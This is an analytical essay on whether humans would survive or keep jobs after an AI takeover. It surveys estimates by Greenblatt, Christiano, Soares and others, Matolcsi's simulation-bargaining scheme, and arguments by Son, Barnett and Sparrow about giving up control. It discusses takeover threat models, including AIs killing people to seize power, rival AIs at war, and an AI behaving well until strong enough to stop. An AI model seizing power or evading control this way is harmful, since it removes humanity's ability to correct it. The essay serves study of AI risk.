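The economist Smith (2024) makes the best-known recent defense of comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at every task. In his example, a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would waste $1,000 an hour, so it makes sense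 to have the human treat patients.

This works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting the number of humans. Smith thinks computing power could be such a limit, because humans don't run on it. Critics often tell him that he doesn't realize how cheap computing power will get. He replies that a world with more AI would be richer and would have more valuable uses for it, so there would always be something better for AI to do than the jobs where its advantage was smallest.

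Energy is different, because humans and AI both need it. If people could make more computing power simply by using more energy, Smith says, it could make economic sense to starve humans to make more AI. He explains the fate of horses the same way. Their food was getting cheaper, but they also needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and both were more profitable when used for something else. He also mentions that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He expects most governments to step in before AI does anything similar.

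When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers thought he had promised good jobs no matter how capable AI became. He had said only that such jobs were possible. He now presented the essay as an argument for laws to stop data centers from using too much of the land and energy that humans need.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith* (March 2024), Newman asked Smith why a planetary overlord who wanted only to increase material wealth would feed a population of inefficient workers instead of putting everything into chip factories. Smith answered that this resembled the textbook case in which one person is born owning all the world's resources and everyone else starves. He said that a limit on the energy going to data centers would prevent it. Newman thinks this moves the argument from economics to politics, because it now relies on governments refusing to let people starve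 rather than on comparative advantage to keep them fed.

The two men ended up agreeing on most of this. People would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited the resources that went into AI. Without such a limit, they could still live on a share of the wealth, for example if governments nationalized natural resources and paid out the proceeds. Without either, a potentially large part of the population would fall into poverty, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of all kinds.

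Tabarrok (2025), another defender, argues in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of total income for at least 200 years, even though machines now do almost all the tasks people did in 1800. He also says that the incomes of less skilled workers rose a lot while they competed with growing numbers of more able people. This is good evidence that automation has not made labor worthless so far. But each of those more able people took around twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a company can copy an AI as fast as it can get computers to run it on. Tabarrok begins his post by quoting Ricardo, who feared that machinery might be "injurious to the labouring class".

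Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* says that algorithms have overtaken radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but radiologists still talk to patients, coordinate with other clinicians and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built a web tool showing that humans would have something useful to do even if AIs were much better at everything. He has acknowledged that this would not be enough to ensure that humans flourished.

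### From wages to survival

These arguments are about an economy with courts, taxes and human owners. Smith says he assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that AI might one day successfully demand ownership of itself. If he is right about jobs, people have less reason to fear unemployment. It does not follow that an AI takeover would be less bad, because a takeover would remove the conditions his argument depends on. Humans would then face Newman's overlord with no power to limit its energy or tax its wealth.

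People can confuse the claim that humans will keep earning wages with the claim that humans will survive, because "humans will always have something to offer" sounds like a reason to expect both. Smith's essay is not an argument for survival, though an accelerationist might cite it as one.

Smith thinks a superintelligence would probably spare humans, but for reasons other than trade. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he said he was not very afraid of superintelligent AI destroying humanity. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (February 2026), he explains that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and that he expects the same of smarter AI. He thinks an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would already understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide.

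The comparison with rich societies is weak support for this. Those societies may be peaceful largely because their neighbors can fight back and are more valuable to trade with than to conquer, which might not be true of humans facing a superintelligence. Smith himself writes in the same essay that an AI in control of mining, chip production and robot factories could "safely dispense with humanity".

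He has also become more worried about AI in general. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he told Shapira that he now put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent, ten times his earlier figure, though he still thought a superintelligence had very little reason to kill people. His main fear is that somebody will order an obedient AI to design and release a deadly virus.

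## The claim that a little care would be enough

Some researchers who consider AI takeover a serious danger still think many humans could survive one, because an AI would need to care about humans only slightly to spare them.

### What an indifferent AI would do

The argument took shape partly in reply to Nate Soares. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), he imagines an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and argues that it would still destroy them. Plants and animals contain energy that the AI could burn to speed up its work. The Sun has far more energy, but Soares points out that the AI could take both, and that Earth would freeze once it had taken the Sun's. Humans could also build a second superintelligence, which might become a rival to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent this.

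Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that Soares should have put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from speed. Building up industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people, and he estimated that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by more like a month than a year. He thought the energy in plants and animals hardly mattered by comparison, and that a powerful AI could guard against a human rebellion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

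When so little is at stake, even a tiny preference for keeping humans alive or for getting rid of them could decide the outcome. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He expects most societies would spend much more than that on odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than that about the civilization that created it.

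Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause of those deaths was war between powerful AIs, because a delay of a few days would barely hurt AIs as a whole but could make one of them lose the war.

Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that didn't care at all. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI would build an improved imitation of humans, and he counts that as killing them. He also doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

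### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, turned this kind of reasoning into a detailed estimate. He guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about 50 percent of people would die in expectation, and that there would be about a 25 percent chance of extinction. The 50 percent figure is an average over all the ways a takeover might go, weighted by how likely each one is, not a forecast that half of humanity would die.

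Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. He would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains so that they approved of it, or if it copied their minds into a computer, which researchers call uploading, when they would have objected. People who agreed to be uploaded would count as alive.

He considers three causes of death: the AI's industrial expansion, a wish to kill people, and the takeover itself.

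An AI that kept building factories and power plants would eventually boil the oceans or take Earth apart for materials, so it would have to slow down to spare humans. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that sets out later can reach slightly fewer galaxies. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could ever reach.

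He then asks whether an AI would give up that much to keep humans alive. He estimates an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a slight motive to do so, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would fail to protect them. Multiplying 85 percent by the remaining 80 percent gives a 68 percent chance that such a motive would protect humans, which he rounds to 70.

A slight motive to keep humans around might fail for several reasons. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed like a large loss. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. An AI might also never get around to acting on the motive, just as human organizations rarely do well at tasks that take few resources, are unrelated to their other work and have very low priority.

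Greenblatt makes two small adjustments. He gives a 30 percent chance that the AI would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on humans, and he allows that some AIs wouldn't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people, which includes a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone.

Humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it might pick up specific desires about them, including a wish to kill them. It might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, and gives it an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction.

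An AI might kill people to take over or to stay in power, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. A weaker AI would be more dangerous in this respect, because it would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing people. However, an AI might want to keep human allies for a while.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people die in expectation, including the cases of extinction |
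| A wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die in expectation |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die in expectation |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, or about 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt guesses that about 35 percent of people would die, which adds 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore roughly half of the world's eight billion people, or about four billion.

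Slight care helps with only one of the three causes of death, industrial expansion. Greenblatt says it is unlikely to do much about deaths from the takeover itself or from a wish to kill, because preventing those would require the AI to make humans a high priority. Even if slight care were certain and always prevented deaths from industrial expansion, the takeover itself would still kill about a quarter of humanity in expectation, by his numbers.

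An AI that cared slightly about humans might not give them a pleasant life either. Keeping people in shelters while it boiled the oceans would take fewer resources than preserving Earth's environment, and keeping them as uploads would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI had.

### Where slight care would come from

The 85 percent covers two different motives. The AI might care a little about humans for their own sake, or it might expect someone else to reward it for sparing them. When a reader asked how much weight each had, Greenblatt guessed 60 percent for the reward and 40 percent for kindness, though he said he didn't really know.

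The case for kindness starts with humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. Christiano argues that they spend far more than a millionth of their resources on weak creatures that can do nothing for them. Humans kill cows because they gain something from it, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He adds that developers train AI on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward it for seeming kind.

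*Niceness is unnatural*, an opposing forum post, says that human niceness has many particular details. A very different mind would fill in those details differently, and humans might not recognize the result as niceness. Yudkowsky has made a similar argument by listing features of human history that made people kind, such as living in groups that traded favors. Christiano thinks such a list supports his side, because if many separate things can each produce some kindness, it would be surprising if an AI had no equivalent of any of them.

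He does find one difference between humans and AI worrying. Evolution shaped humans mostly while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a handicap in that training, enough training would eventually remove it. Rewarding an AI for seeming kind also has the problem Alexander raised about curiosity, since the AI may learn some other aim that produces the same behavior.

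It is hard to tell from a single example how common kindness is among possible minds. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain that an AI would have none, but it does little to show that the chance of it having some is as high as 50 percent.

### Rewards from aliens and other civilizations

In the simpler version of the reward argument, an AI spreads through space and eventually meets aliens. Some of them might care about humans, much as people care about rare animals, and be willing to pay for them. An AI that expected this would have a reason to keep humans alive, or at least to store a record of their brains. Doing so would take so few resources that a few interested aliens would be enough to make it worthwhile. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored brains to aliens, but says this is not usually what people are hoping for when they ask why AI would kill them.

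In the stranger version, the AI never has to meet anyone. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) explains how it might work:

1. A civilization similar to humanity succeeds in aligning its AI and spreads across a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of worlds that are about to build superintelligence. They are convincing enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
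3. If the AI in a simulation leaves the humans alone and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the civilization reveals itself and gives the AI ten real planets. If the AI harms them, the best it can hope for is a server to run on.
4. An AI that takes over the real Earth can work all this out. It can't tell whether it is in one of the simulations, so it spares the humans in case it is.

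By sparing humans, the AI gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is one of these simulations. If *p* is the probability that the AI is in such a simulation, and it only wants as many planets as possible, it should spare humans when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above one in eleven. The AI could therefore think its world was probably real and still spare them. Researchers call this kind of arrangement acausal trade, in which the two sides never communicate and each acts on its best guess about what the other would do.

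Some physicists believe that history splits into branches, so humanity might survive in some and not in others. Soares doubts that the survivors would have enough resources to help the others. If humanity were 75 lucky coin flips away from success, only about one branch in 38 billion trillion would succeed, and everything the survivors had would barely buy a single star for the others. The survivors might also prefer to keep their planets for themselves.

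Matolcsi replies that the count could start 200 years ago, when history could still have gone more ways. He also says that only a few people would have to contribute, and promises to do so himself if he gets the chance. He would deduct from the AI's ten planets for each person it killed while taking power, but still thinks a takeover could be very violent.

The plan works only if someone solves the problem that humanity failed to solve and then chooses to give up planets for strangers. The AI would also have to take that possibility seriously, and Greenblatt admits it isn't obvious that it would. The plan gives an AI a coherent reason to spare humans, but most people would probably be alarmed to learn how much of a 50 percent estimate depends on it.

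### Why slight care might buy nothing

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who enjoys peaches a hundred times as much as apples, at the same price, doesn't spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples and may never buy one.

Another reader, who doubted the estimate for different reasons, gave an example of how a little care could fail to protect humans. Suppose an AI loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. But a galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion stars. If sparing humans caused a delay that lost the AI one such galaxy, it would kill them all, even if that galaxy were only a billionth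 of what it could reach. Yudkowsky made a similar point with his example of Bernard Arnault's $77.

The outcome would change if the AI valued each additional galaxy less than the one before, or if it valued variety and kept a small part of its resources for minor interests.

Greenblatt replied that by slight care he meant something different, a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever one has, however much that is. He finds this fairly natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But he agrees that an AI interested only in how the universe's matter ended up arranged would be willing to do so. So the 85 percent has to be the chance that an AI would care in this particular way, or would expect a large enough reward. The chance that it would merely prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise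 identical one without them could be much higher, but that preference wouldn't protect anyone.

### Caring about the wrong thing

An AI might also spend the billionth on something that humans would hate, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. They suppose that an AI picks up millions of small preferences from its surroundings, including one for free people to get what they want. They think its other preferences would distort that one. Humans who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them.

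Even without distortion, there are many ways to give free people what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several as illustrations, not predictions. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold everyone to the moral values of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or it might put everyone's uploads in a simulation and not intervene, and the first to master the system would rule the others until the stars died out.

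Christiano thinks this makes ordinary kindness sound much harder than it is. If people wanted to help a weaker species and its members said they would hate the proposed help as much as being murdered, most people would try something else. An AI that cared a little about what humans wanted could ask them. This seems a good answer to the more grotesque examples, though it works less well against harm that people would agree to one step at a time.

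After the exchange with Christiano, Soares said he had become more open to the idea that an AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it liked. He gave this at least a one in 1,000 chance. He had not tried to work out how confident he was that humans would simply end up dead, but wasn't sure he would go above 90 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares sound more certain in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, where they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They say the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't a claim of complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralyzed.

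### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin says he thinks superintelligence will probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He doubts that an AI would kill billions as a side effect of its industry and leave the rest alone. Such an AI would have to care enough about humans to take power from them without violence, but not enough to avoid killing billions of them later. He also argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and that either they would win or the AI would exterminate them.

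He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the others. He also expects a society's defenses to hold for a time and then fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. Levin calls the airliner comparison loose, and it can't show which kind of accident a takeover would resemble. Greenblatt points out that human coups often kill surprisingly few people, but coup leaders usually want a population to rule, and an AI might not.

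Levin gives these overall odds:

- a 29 percent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo
- an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people
- a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent

Levin's odds cover every way that superintelligence might turn out, including those in which it never takes over, so the 63 percent isn't the chance of surviving a takeover. If superintelligence does take over, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. He doesn't show how he calculated this, but counting the 29 and 8 percent as the takeovers, and supposing that half of humanity dies in the 8 percent, gives 33 out of 37, or 89 percent. If that is how he did it, he allows for almost no takeovers in which nearly everyone lives, which makes him much more pessimistic than Greenblatt.

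### Where the gap comes from

These estimates differ mostly because people disagree about how likely an AI is to have the right kind of motive. The skeptical reader who came up with the example of the AI with points put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent, most of it from possible trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 15 percent in his first calculation lowers the chance that slight care would protect humans from industrial expansion from 68 percent to 12 percent.

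Leaving out outside rewards also changes the result a lot. Greenblatt has put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the necessary sense at roughly 50 percent. If kindness is the only motive, the same calculation gives 40 percent.

People also disagree about how hard the AI would have to fight. An AI that could take over without much resistance could be gentle, whereas one at war with humans or other AIs might kill billions even if it would rather not. Soares expects one AI to pull ahead quickly, which should make him more hopeful than Christiano on this point. He is less hopeful overall because he thinks this AI almost certainly won't care about humans in the right way.

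A smaller part of the gap comes from different definitions of death. Soares counts it as death if an AI destroys people's bodies and later runs copies of their minds, while Greenblatt would count those people as alive if they had agreed to it. Greenblatt doesn't think this difference affects his totals much.

These numbers are all guesses. No AI has ever taken over the world, so there is no record of how often people survive a takeover, and nobody can test whether an AI that doesn't exist yet would give up a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. In the comments under Soares's post, someone who appears to be Greenblatt first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then at about a third after thinking a bit more, and later at perhaps 20 percent. Breaking an estimate into steps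 shows readers which step they disagree with, but the result is only as good as the guesses that went into it. Greenblatt thinks that even large changes in these numbers should barely affect what people do about AI.

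## Whether survival would make an AI takeover a small risk

Greenblatt thinks that, on average, about half of humanity would survive an AI takeover, and he still considers takeover a grave danger. Others who expect humans to survive have concluded that it is not a grave danger, and some of them use this conclusion to argue against regulation or for faster AI development.

### Bees, goldfish and trading partners

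One essayist on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) imagines bees in 10,000 BC writing papers to warn that humans will soon be able to reshape the world and might ruin it for bees, on purpose or by accident. The essayist says the warning would be true but the bees would be giving the danger too much weight. Humans turned out to need pollination, so they now have a reason to look after bees.

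According to the essayist, powerful creatures mostly cooperate with weaker ones, avoid them or ignore them. Humans, for example, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. A superintelligence would be better than humans at killing, but also at cooperating and keeping out of the way. The essayist concludes that greater ability is no reason to expect a worse mix of outcomes than we already see in nature. On this argument, the risk depends on what a misaligned AI would do with its power, as well as on whether one will exist and whether humans could stop it.

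That is a fair request, and Greenblatt's estimate is an attempt to meet it. But being ignored protects a species only while nobody wants its habitat, as with Schmidhuber's frogs, and the essayist admits that many rainforest species have done much worse. The point about ability also depends on the assumption that killing and cooperating would become easier at about the same rate. Nobody knows whether they would, and that uncertainty doesn't justify the assumption.

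The essayist also sets a low bar for a good outcome. He or she suggests that an AI might "farm" humans and that this need not be a catastrophe, because Bengal cats seem better off for not having to hunt. People kill huge numbers of mosquitoes, but the essayist doesn't count that as catastrophic for mosquitoes as a class. By the same standard, an AI could kill billions of people without causing a catastrophe, as long as enough were left.

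The essay recommends no policy, but Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, has concluded that people need to "move beyond the idea of controlling, teaching, and managing AI" and think about how to live in harmony with it. He said this in December 2025 to Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets with Chairman Masayoshi Son on December 5*. RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* reports that at the same meeting he said superintelligence would be 10,000 times smarter than humans, the same gap he sees between humans and goldfish. He said that people try to make their pets happy and that a superintelligence doesn't eat protein. When he added, "They don't need to eat us - don't worry," Lee laughed and said he was now a bit concerned.

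An AI that doesn't need protein could still want people's land, energy or atoms, and few people who worry about AI expect it to eat anyone. Son may expect superintelligence to share human values. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, a message to investors, he writes that it must operate in harmony with human reason and morality. But somebody would have to give it those values, which would be hard to do after giving up on teaching it. Fortune (2023) reported that Son had compared people who resisted the technology to goldfish, and two years later he expected everyone to become like goldfish.

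Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He argues that intelligence and compassion tend to grow together, since mammals are smarter and more caring than reptiles, and humans can feel for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals can. He admits that nobody can be certain AI won't cause human extinction. But he thinks it is now almost impossible to halt development, and that people should worry most about fear-mongering, which could drive the work underground or lead to rules that give control to a small elite.

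Mammals may be caring because they evolved to raise their young, not because they are intelligent, and humans, the most intelligent mammals, run factory farms. But Goertzel doesn't rely on intelligence alone. He also wants developers to design AI for reflection and moral agency and then raise it well. That is a plan for aligning AI, so it offers little reassurance about an AI whose developers failed to align it.

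In April 2024, Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI startup Mechanize, listed in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* the ideas that make him more optimistic about AI and "less likely to support heavy regulations" on it. One is that misaligned AIs will probably fit into society, win legal rights, get jobs and trade with humans, and that humans may well gain from this. He doubts any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. He also thinks alignment will be fairly easy, societies usually regulate new technology too much, and AI could do a lot for the health of people alive today.

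Barnett told one blogger that he puts the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5 percent, if AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. With eight billion people, that is an expected 400 million deaths. He accepts this risk because he thinks faster AI development could save billions of lives and doubts that a pause would make a violent takeover much less likely. His case for speed therefore depends on those two judgments as well as on how a misaligned AI would treat people.

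Greenblatt replied under Barnett's post that AI is "massively underregulated". He said this was true even leaving aside the difficulty of alignment, because it would harm the United States if foreign actors stole a system that could greatly speed up AI research. Both men expect many humans to survive misaligned AI, but they disagree about regulation.

### Arguments that sound like survival claims

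A person can think that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity without believing any survival claim. One commenter understood Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, to put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million, and asked him why. Achiam may have thought that powerful enough AI would not exist by then, that misalignment would never get bad enough to cause a takeover, or that a takeover would leave some people alive. Only the last reason is a survival claim, and someone who gives it could still think that a takeover was likely.

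Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that AI won't want power in the first place. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders have made most dogs friendly by getting rid of the ones that attack people. Developers, customers and regulators are likewise selecting for AI that is helpful and harmless. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has argued that competition between companies and between militaries amounts to natural selection and will make AI selfish. The essayist replies that humans still decide which systems to develop and release, and suggests that developers aim for something like the talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it. An AI that submissive would never resist being switched off.

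If the essayist is right, a takeover is unlikely, and it hardly matters what an AI in power would do. But the essay is pessimistic about that, so it counts against the claim that a power-seeking AI would spare humans. It calls creating superintelligent beings with the drives of evolved creatures "a terrible idea" and says only that there is no sign that anyone is about to do so. The comparison with dogs also has a weakness, because a breeder finds out fairly quickly which dogs bite, whereas an AI might behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to.

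Other people accept that AI might replace humans and don't much mind. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives two examples. At Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. And a website promoting the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement declared, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure."

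Page's remarks and the website's text were statements of values, not predictions that humans would survive. Quillian was likewise stating a value when he expressed loyalty to intelligent life in any medium.

Alexander says he could take either side, depending on what the successors were like. He could accept robots and cyborgs that settled the galaxy, made art, argued about philosophy and remembered humans fondly, but not an unconscious machine that turned everything into paperclips. He also imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably just as conscious, but he bets that even Page would side with the humans. In his view, beings that want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to let AI replace humans if it didn't want to do so by force. An AI that seized power violently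 would probably not meet that condition, even if it let a lot of people live.

### Counting lives and counting control

If survival claims are at least partly right, preventing a takeover would save fewer lives. An effort that lowers the probability of takeover by one percentage point would save 72 million lives in expectation if a takeover would kill 90 percent of the world's eight billion people (8 billion × 0.9 × 0.01). It would save 40 million if a takeover would kill 50 percent, and 20 million if it would kill 25 percent.

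Someone who counts only lives and lowers their estimate of the deaths from 90 to 25 percent should therefore value the effort less than a third as much as before. But 20 million lives would still justify a very large effort.

But humans would also lose control of the future, however many of them survived. Suppose someone values control of the future at 9 units and the lives of everyone now alive at 1. If a takeover killed half of humanity, the loss would be 9 units for control and half a unit for lives. The table also shows the loss for someone with the opposite priorities.

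| Share of people who would die | Lives saved by a one-point cut | Loss if control counts 9 and lives 1 | Loss if control counts 1 and lives 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 million | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 40 million | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 20 million | 9.25 | 3.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 9 | 1 |

For the person who cares mostly about control, reducing deaths from 90 percent of people to 50 percent lowers the loss only from 9.9 to 9.5, and a takeover that killed nobody would still be a loss of 9. For the person who cares mostly about present lives, a takeover that killed nobody would be only about a ninth as bad as one that killed 90 percent.

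The weights are invented, and in the table humans either keep control completely or lose it completely. If an AI ran the world much as humans would have wanted, losing control would matter less.

### Whose values make survival matter

Survival matters most to people who care mainly about those alive today. Barnett leans this way, but he says he wouldn't want to cure aging if doing so raised the probability of human extinction by something like 40 percentage points. For someone who cared only about present people, an AI that took over, cured aging and treated everyone well might even be better than human rule, in which case preventing the takeover would do harm. A lot would depend on whether the AI really treated people well.

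A person who cares most about the human species continuing would give more weight to Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction than to his 50 percent figure for deaths, because a takeover that killed 99 percent of people would still leave about 80 million, enough to carry on the species. Survival claims would reassure this person even if they covered only a small population kept in a reserve. Barnett thinks it is a mistake to care more about the species in the abstract than about the people who are alive.

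Longtermists give great weight to everyone who might live in the future, who could far outnumber the eight billion people alive today. They therefore think the survival of those eight billion matters much less than what happens to the rest of the universe afterward. Greenblatt thinks misaligned AI would probably make that future much less good.

Matthew Barnett questions whether human survival would make an AI takeover a small risk. In February 2024, in his thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he pointed out that an asteroid would leave nothing in place of humans, whereas AI would replace them with other beings. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible and don't care which species has it, so they might prefer a vast population of contented AIs to a small human one. To them, human survival and human control matter little in themselves. They might see little loss in a takeover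 that killed everyone, or an enormous loss in one that killed nobody, depending on whether the AIs were conscious and how well their lives went.

Kokotajlo replied in the thread that relatively few effective altruists hold such a pure form of utilitarianism. Another commenter, Emre Kaplan, argued that the change AI brings will very likely be irreversible and people are still learning about AI, so taking more time lowers the chance of getting stuck with a bad result. This argument should appeal to people with a wider range of values. Kaplan thinks that raising the chance of a utopia, rather than a mediocre outcome, by 2 percent matters far more than getting there ten years sooner.

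Barnett objected that the same reasoning would have supported delaying the Industrial Revolution. Perhaps it would have, but people who disliked what factories were doing could still pass laws about them, and later generations could improve those laws. People living under a superintelligence they didn't control would have no such chance to correct a mistake.

### Kind owners

Sparrow thinks that losing control would be a disaster even if the AI were kind. On Pettit's account of freedom, unchecked power over people is domination even if nobody uses it. A government can avoid dominating its citizens because they can challenge what it does and, in the end, overthrow it. Humans could not overthrow a superintelligence or stop it from doing what it wanted, so Sparrow concludes that it would dominate them whether or not it ever harmed them.

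Sparrow considers a friendly AI that asks people what they want and then does it, as a civil service might. He replies that people would still depend on its willingness to listen. He also considers an AI that could never want to act against humanity. He admits that ideas about freedom are hard to apply to this case, but he doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Fixing its motives forever would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests were slightly wrong.

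He borrows a test from Pettit, who says free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans couldn't do that with a superintelligence. They would have good reason to pander to it, much as dogs work to please the people who feed them.

The best reply is that these humans might live well even though they would not be free. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" is too vague a word, because it covers both a world in which humans receive less than 1 percent of all income but live very well and are treated well, and much worse worlds. People in the good version might be richer, healthier and safer than almost anyone is now. Many people already live at the mercy of somebody more powerful. Sparrow himself says that many women and many employees will recognize the position he describes, and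 he accepts that there might be circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets.

This reply shows that domination needn't be as bad as extinction, but not that the loss would be small, because the good treatment would have to last and humans could do nothing to ensure that. An employee can sometimes leave a bad boss, and a country can sometimes remove a bad government, but humans would have no way out if the AI changed its mind or another AI replaced it.

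Barnett also thinks it would be morally bad for AIs to seize power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, for humans to hand it over willingly through law and trade. Consent answers part of Sparrow's complaint, since people would have chosen their position. But they might not be able to reverse that choice later, and their children would have had no say in it.

Sparrow's argument implies that a well-aligned superintelligence is nearly as bad as a misaligned one, because either could do as it liked with humans. Successful alignment would save people from cruelty and death but not from domination. Sparrow accepts this, calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction, and says that people should reconsider researching AI at all. Someone who shares his priorities should value alignment research much less than a ban on building superintelligence. People who care about control mainly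 because of what a misaligned AI would do with the future can value both.

### When the death toll should change priorities

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says it "probably shouldn't alter your actions much" whether you expect a takeover to kill 25 percent of people or 90 percent, or whether you put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or 90 percent. Either way, humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse. For the person in the table who cares mostly about control, raising the share of people killed from 25 to 90 percent raises the loss from 9.25 to 9.9, or about 7 percent. That difference is tiny compared with the disagreement over how likely a takeover is.

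Greenblatt says this holds on "typical worldviews". It can fail for someone who counts only present lives, especially if preventing a takeover would also lead to deaths. Suppose that slowing AI development by a year would lower the probability of takeover by one percentage point, but that 30 million people (a made-up number, roughly half of all deaths in a year) would die waiting for medicines AI could have invented. If a takeover would kill 90 or 50 percent of people, slowing down saves an expected 72 or 40 million lives, which is more than the 30 million lost. If a takeover would kill 25 percent, slowing down saves only 20 million, and this person should oppose the delay.

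The person who counts control as 9 and lives as 1 would slow down in all three cases. On that scale, 30 million lives count for less than 0.004, while lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point counts for at least 0.09. So an argument about deaths that would matter little to Greenblatt could be decisive for an accelerationist who wants faster medical progress.

The death toll can also affect which projects are worth funding. Greenblatt mentions that some measures might reduce deaths without stopping a takeover in the long run. For example, several rogue AIs might be loose at once, and one might start a pandemic to try to gain power. Pandemic defenses would be worth more to someone who expected billions of such deaths than to someone who expected almost none.

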